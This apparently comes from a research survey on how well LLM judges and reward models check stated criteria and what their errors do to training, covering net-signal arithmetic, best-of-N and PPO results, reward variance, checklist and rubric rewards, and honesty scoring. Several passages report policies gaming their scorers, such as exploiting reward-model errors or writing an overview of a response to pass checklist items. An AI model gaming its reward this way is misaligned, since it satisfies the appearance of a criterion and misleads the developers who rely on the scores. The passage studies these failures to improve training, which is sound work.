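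Newer judges still sometimes pass responses that fail a criterion or fail responses that meet it. Researchers continue to build tests of single-criterion judgments, such as *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes errors by more recent models on research and coding tasks. One criterion required a coding agent to merge similar tests into parameterised ones. GPT-5.4 noticed that some tests were parameterised and passed the work, overlooking others that were still repetitive. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer for not explicitly calling a safeguard necessary, although the criterion didn't require the answer to say so. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each model makes such errors.

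*ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with several constraints, found that replacing one judge with another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points. The ranking of the models stayed stable, so the judges differed mainly in how strict they were. Pass rates from different judges are therefore not comparable, even on the same responses and checklist.

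## What the scores imply for training on stated criteria

A model trained on a scorer's judgments learns the scorer's mistakes. The damage depends on how often the scorer is wrong and whether its mistakes follow a pattern.

### Random errors weaken the signal, systematic errors can reverse it

Suppose a scorer labels pairs of responses for training, and each label is right with probability p, whatever the pair contains. A right label pushes the policy towards the criterion and a wrong one pushes it away. On average, the push is:

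net signal = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

GPT-4 scored 73% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. At that accuracy, 73 of every 100 labels push the policy the right way and 27 push it the wrong way, for a net signal of 0.46. The policy still learns the criterion, but more slowly, and extra data can make up for this. A reward model trained on these labels would also learn the right order. Its Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest when it scored the better response higher by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1 point.

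A scorer could also reach 73% accuracy by being right on every pair about format and wrong on every pair about length, if 27% of the pairs are about length and the rest are about format. Training on its scores would then reward the policy as consistently for breaking length limits as for following format rules. More data would reinforce the mistake, and majority voting wouldn't remove it.

Below 50%, the net signal is negative. ChatGPT's 32% on the adversarial pairs gives −0.36.

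Kendall's tau without ties is also 2p − 1, so the IF-RewardBench scores are roughly net signals. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.133, a weak signal in the right direction. GLM-4.6 scored −0.568 on the instructions from IHEval, in which the system prompt and the user often disagree. A developer who used that judge with the same judging prompt to train a model to obey system prompts would probably teach it to ignore them when the user disagreed.

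### How many conflicting pairs it takes

Real training data mix pairs in which the better-looking response meets the criterion with pairs in which it doesn't. ChatGPT's two LLMBar scores give a rough idea of what happens as the second kind becomes more common. If a share q of the pairs are like the adversarial set and the rest are like the natural set, then:

accuracy = 0.79(1 − q) + 0.32q = 0.79 − 0.47q

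Accuracy falls to 50% when q is 0.29/0.47, or about 62%. The last column below shows the net signal for appearance, calculated as if the better-looking response were right in every natural pair. This overstates how often the better-looking response is right.

| Conflicting pairs | Accuracy | Net signal for the criterion | Net signal for appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 25% | 67% | 0.35 | 0.53 |
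| 50% | 56% | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 62% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 44% | −0.13 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 32% | −0.36 | 0.36 |

At the break-even point, the labels give the policy no net signal about the criterion, but they still favour the better-looking response in 72% of pairs. Appearance is rewarded more strongly than the criterion long before that point. When half the pairs conflict, the signal for appearance is about four times as strong as the signal for the criterion.

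The 62% is approximate, because the filter Zeng and colleagues used probably lowered ChatGPT's adversarial score. But the scores of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which was not part of the filter, give nearly the same break-even point, 61%. GPT-4 has no break-even point, because it scored above 50% on both sets.

### Are such conflicts rare in practice?

Few real pairs may resemble LLMBar's adversarial set, because the researchers searched for misleading pairs and the wrong response often came from a stronger writer. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes all the responses, so they differ less in polish. The IFEval part of PPE also compares responses from the same model. Most scorers got between 54% and 64% of those pairs right, so their right choices exceeded their wrong ones by 8 to 28 percentage points. For checkable constraints, the signal is therefore probably usually weak rather than reversed.

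But rare conflicts between polish and a rule can still determine whether the rule works, because developers state a rule mainly for cases in which the model would otherwise do something else. If polished responses always obeyed the rule, rewarding polish would be enough to teach it.

Training can also create conflicts between a stated criterion and the other qualities a scorer rewards. Suppose the limit is 150 words and the policy's responses are initially 60 to 120 words long. Every response complies, so a scorer that gives higher scores to detail does no harm. As training rewards detail, the responses grow to between 120 and 200 words. The longer response in a pair is then often the one that breaks the limit, and the scorer scores it higher. Training can remove conflicts too. If every response becomes equally polished, polish no longer affects which one scores higher, and accuracy drifts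 towards chance instead of below it.

Measuring this would require tracking the share of conflicting pairs during training, which none of the experiments below did. Indirect evidence suggests that a benchmark can overstate a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. One trained only on pairs from a public dataset agreed with ArmoRM on 76.2% of the dataset's pairs but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. The net signal was therefore 0.17 on the policy's pairs, compared with 0.52 on the dataset's, even before training had changed the policy.

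### Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results fairly well

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a chat model without preference training, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Each reward model picked one response per prompt. Across the reward models, average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses picked.

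The correlation was lower for IFEval, the test closest to stated criteria. Malik and colleagues note that IFEval results also have less in common with results on the other tests. A reward model's overall score is therefore a weaker guide for a developer who cares mainly about following constraints.

Correlations also look stronger when the scorers vary widely in quality. Across 17 of the reward models, benchmark and best-of-16 scores have a correlation of about 0.9, but this falls to about 0.65 when three weak models are excluded. The benchmark is therefore useful for identifying bad reward models but less reliable for choosing between good ones.

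Wen and colleagues tested how well fifteen judges and reward models pick responses that meet constraints. They took 300 new instructions from a chat service and had a language model write eight responses to each. People judged every response against a checklist. Each judge or reward model then picked the best response to each instruction, and the researchers recorded the share of constraints that the chosen response met.

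The scorers' published results show how well each benchmark predicts their ranking on this task. The measure below is the share of scorer pairs that a benchmark ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly, using scores obtained without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Agreement with best-of-8 order |
|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench | 0.83 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.63 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.61 |
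| IFBench | 0.58 |

IF-RewardBench does better, but it had an advantage because the same team annotated both sets by the same procedure, and the responses came from the same 16 language models. With only 15 scorers, the gap could also be partly due to chance.

The choice of scorer made a modest difference to how many constraints the final responses met. GPT-5 mini's picks met 85.7%, the highest share. Llama 3.1 8B's picks met 79.6%, and they were probably close to random, since the model had a tau of zero on IF-RewardBench.

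Giving the judges a checklist did not improve their picks, although it had improved their rankings on IF-RewardBench. GLM-4.6's picks met 81.7% of constraints with a checklist and 83.7% without one. Ties may explain this, because Wen and colleagues averaged the quality of responses that a judge scored equally.

### Reinforcement learning depends on more than the score

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured performance as the average score on nine tests of general ability, where the starting model scored 54.1.

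| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with Tulu training data | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, with Skywork data only | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Weak model A | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Weak model B | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
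| Weak model C | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score did not further improve the resulting policy. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8.

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but they barely improved the policy in training. The policy's starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, also wrote the responses in the best-of-16 test. These reward models could therefore rank its responses well before any training took place, so the problem must have arisen once the policy started to change. Malik and colleagues tried a second setting for the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, and the gap remained. They recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model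 to a model from the policy's own family, instead of using the published reward model directly.

The weak models, which the researchers deliberately made with flipped preference labels, show the difference between random and systematic error. Model B scored 51% to 54% on several pairwise benchmarks, close to guessing, and the policy trained with it ended at the same score it started with. Model C scored 22% to 40%, well below chance, and the policy trained with it lost 16 points.

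These results are limited evidence about stated criteria because they come from a single starting policy and the nine tests mostly measure other abilities. The researchers also report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a policy that improved and later got worse would still have a good reported score.

### A reward model also has to separate the responses

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. If a policy's likely responses all get almost the same score, the scores provide little signal for changing the policy. Razin and colleagues measure this spread as reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's reward and the mean reward for that prompt.

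They prove that, with everything else fixed, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to:

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Dividing the variance by eight doubles this minimum. Rescaling the scores changes the variance without separating the responses any better, so the researchers put all the reward models' scores on a common scale before comparing the models.

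A perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly. For example, it might rank the policy's likely responses correctly but score them 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, with large differences only among responses the policy almost never writes. A much less accurate reward model can train the policy faster if it scores one good response far above everything else. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

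To test this, Razin and colleagues squeezed ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order, then used them to train a small language model, Pythia-2.8B. The true reward rose much more slowly than with less accurate imitations of ArmoRM that spread the scores out. During the first couple of passes through the data, one imitation even worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imitations and sometimes fell, as the language model exploited their errors.

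High variance alone doesn't guarantee a good result either. Across these reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one pass. The average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94, though there were too few reward models for precise figures. In another experiment, training with the published reward model that had the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. Which reward model worked best also depended on the policy. That fits the PPO results, although Malik and colleagues did not test whether variance explains them.

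If a share f of the policy's responses pass a pass-or-fail criterion, the variance of their scores is f(1 − f). That is 0.25 when half of them pass, about 0.01 when 1% do, and zero when they all pass or all fail. A judge that misses every violation gives all the responses full marks, so the variance is zero and training with that judge teaches the policy nothing about the criterion.

### Checklists in place of a reward model

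A large spread in scores is useful only if it reflects the criterion. In one example from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the user asks for a sentence with the word "dense". Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave one correct sentence 33.1 and another 8.0. A judge with a checklist gave the same two sentences 97.3 and 96.6 out of 100.

The paper's method starts with 130,000 instructions from real conversations. Small language models write responses of varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lists the ways a response could fail. Each failure becomes a yes-or-no question with a weight. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then writes two responses to each instruction. The 72B model scores both responses from 0 to 100 on every question, averaging 25 attempts, and a program also checks the questions that code can verify. The researchers keep the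 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question and train the 7B model on them with DPO.

They also trained the same policy on labels from two off-the-shelf reward models and from the 72B judge without a checklist. The first three columns of results measure how well the policy follows constraints. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the policy's responses to another model's.

| Source of the labels | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | AlpacaEval |
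|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5% | 78.1% | 71.4% | 33.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 68.0% | 82.0% | 69.5% | 44.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 70.2% | 83.5% | 70.4% | 37.6% |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 68.9% | 76.1% | 70.3% | 28.8% |
| 72B judge and programs, with checklist | 72.6% | 84.1% | 75.3% | 36.2% |

Training on the Skywork model's labels raised the AlpacaEval score by 11 points but lowered the IFEval score by 4.5. This would fit a scorer that rewards general appeal more reliably than adherence to constraints, but the IFEval drop could be noise, as could any difference of less than about 5 points on that benchmark. Both reward models also improved InFoBench scores, almost as much as the checklist method did.

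The comparison with the 72B judge is more informative because the same model did the judging both times. When it judged without a checklist, training on its labels made the policy slightly worse on all three constraint tests. When it used a checklist, the policy scored 8 points higher on InFoBench and 5 points higher on FollowBench than it did after training on the labels made without one. Part of the gain came from the programs, since leaving them out lowered the FollowBench result from 75.3% to 73.8%.

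The checklist method got 80.7% as a scorer on Chat Hard, while the Skywork model got 89.9%. Yet the checklist method worked better for training on constraints, at least for this policy.

Grading also took a lot of compute, about four days on eight H100 processors. Using 5 attempts per question instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, though the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

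### Programs and rubrics inside reinforcement learning

Programs can do more of the checking when the criterion allows it. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) use code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge everything else, such as style. They first compared the options on IFBench, their own benchmark for scorers. Code alone got 48.6% of the pairs right, QwQ-32B alone got 37.4%, and the two combined got 58.1%. These scores are low presumably because ties count as failures. Code got 60.6% right on length, format and keywords but only 13.2% on style and content, where QwQ-32B got 48.1%.

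The training set has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. A language model wrote the constraints by reading an existing response and listing ones that the response already met, which makes impossible combinations unlikely. The policy writes 16 responses per instruction, and each response gets two scores. Code gives it 1 if it meets every constraint that code can check, and QwQ-32B gives it 1 if it meets all the others. Otherwise, the score is 0. The reward is the average of the two scores, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and missing one length limit lowers the reward as much as missing every constraint that code can check.

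Such a strict reward works only if some responses pass. On IFEval, the starting models' chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts was more than 20 points higher than their chance of succeeding in a single attempt, so they could already produce good responses for training to reinforce.

| Test | Tulu 3 SFT | After training with VerIF |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 68.4% | 84.5% |
| CFBench | 63.0% | 72.0% |
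| FollowBench | 62.0% | 68.6% |
| SysBench (system prompts) | 33.2% | 54.7% |

The gain on IFEval is far too large to be noise. IFEval's constraints resemble those that the code checked in training, so the smaller gains on CFBench and FollowBench are probably a better guide to other kinds of constraint. The SysBench result is encouraging because the training data contained no system prompts. General abilities did not suffer, and the score on GSM8K, a maths test, rose from 78.8% to 83.4%. Peng and colleagues also found that using code or the language model alone gave clearly worse results than using both.

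*Rubric-Based Benchmarking and Reinforcement Learning for Advancing LLM Instruction Following* (He et al., November 2025) relies on a trained judge. Its method generates a rubric for each prompt, fine-tunes a judge to check responses against it, and adjusts the reward to discourage the policy from gaming the judge. The policy improved by 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complex and multi-turn instructions with rubrics written by experts.

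These gains can't be compared directly because VerIF started from a model without preference training, which had more room to improve than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the tests only partly overlap. But all three methods replace a single overall preference with separate checks of stated requirements.

### Principles that no program can check

For a principle such as honesty, a person or a model has to supply the labels, so they won't be near-perfect like the labels a program supplies. The net-signal formula and the need for variance still apply. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, judges had the most trouble with style and situation, and honesty is probably at least as hard to judge.

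A checklist can make honesty more concrete. For a medical question, it might include "Does the response say that the evidence is mixed?", which a judge can answer more easily than "Is the response honest?" But a response could pass every item and still mislead by leaving something out, and training rewards a policy for finding such gaps. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers dealt with this by adding an item to every checklist on whether the response directly addresses the request and suits its context. That item is a broad principle that a language model has to judge.

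A checklist drawn from the user's request can also omit a principle. On RewardBench's safety section, the checklist method scored 71.4%, compared with 93.0% for the Skywork model and 90.5% for ArmoRM, probably because a checklist drawn from a harmful request lists ways to fulfil it well. Users also seldom ask for honesty explicitly, so a developer would have to add it to every checklist.

The paper also tested labels from a judge that gave separate 1-to-5 ratings for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, then averaged them. The policy trained on these labels scored 69.1% on IFEval and 80.0% on InfoBench, lower than the checklist method on both. Both benchmarks measure how well a model follows constraints, so they don't show whether the policy became more honest.

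Scorers may well make systematic errors about honesty. An answer that admits uncertainty can look less helpful than a confident invention, just as a short correct answer looks worse than a detailed wrong one. On RM-Bench's chat pairs, reward models averaged 31.5% accuracy when the wrong answer was more elaborate, a net signal of −0.37. Those pairs test for factual errors. Dishonesty is harder to define, and it is hard to identify from the text alone because a false sentence can be an honest mistake.

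Before training, a developer can check whether a scorer prefers responses that look better over ones that are more honest. The test uses pairs of the policy's own responses in which the more honest one looks worse, labeled by people. About 100 such pairs are enough to distinguish a scorer that is right 35% of the time from one that guesses. If the scorer is right less than 50% of the time, adding more training data labeled by the same scorer would make the problem worse.
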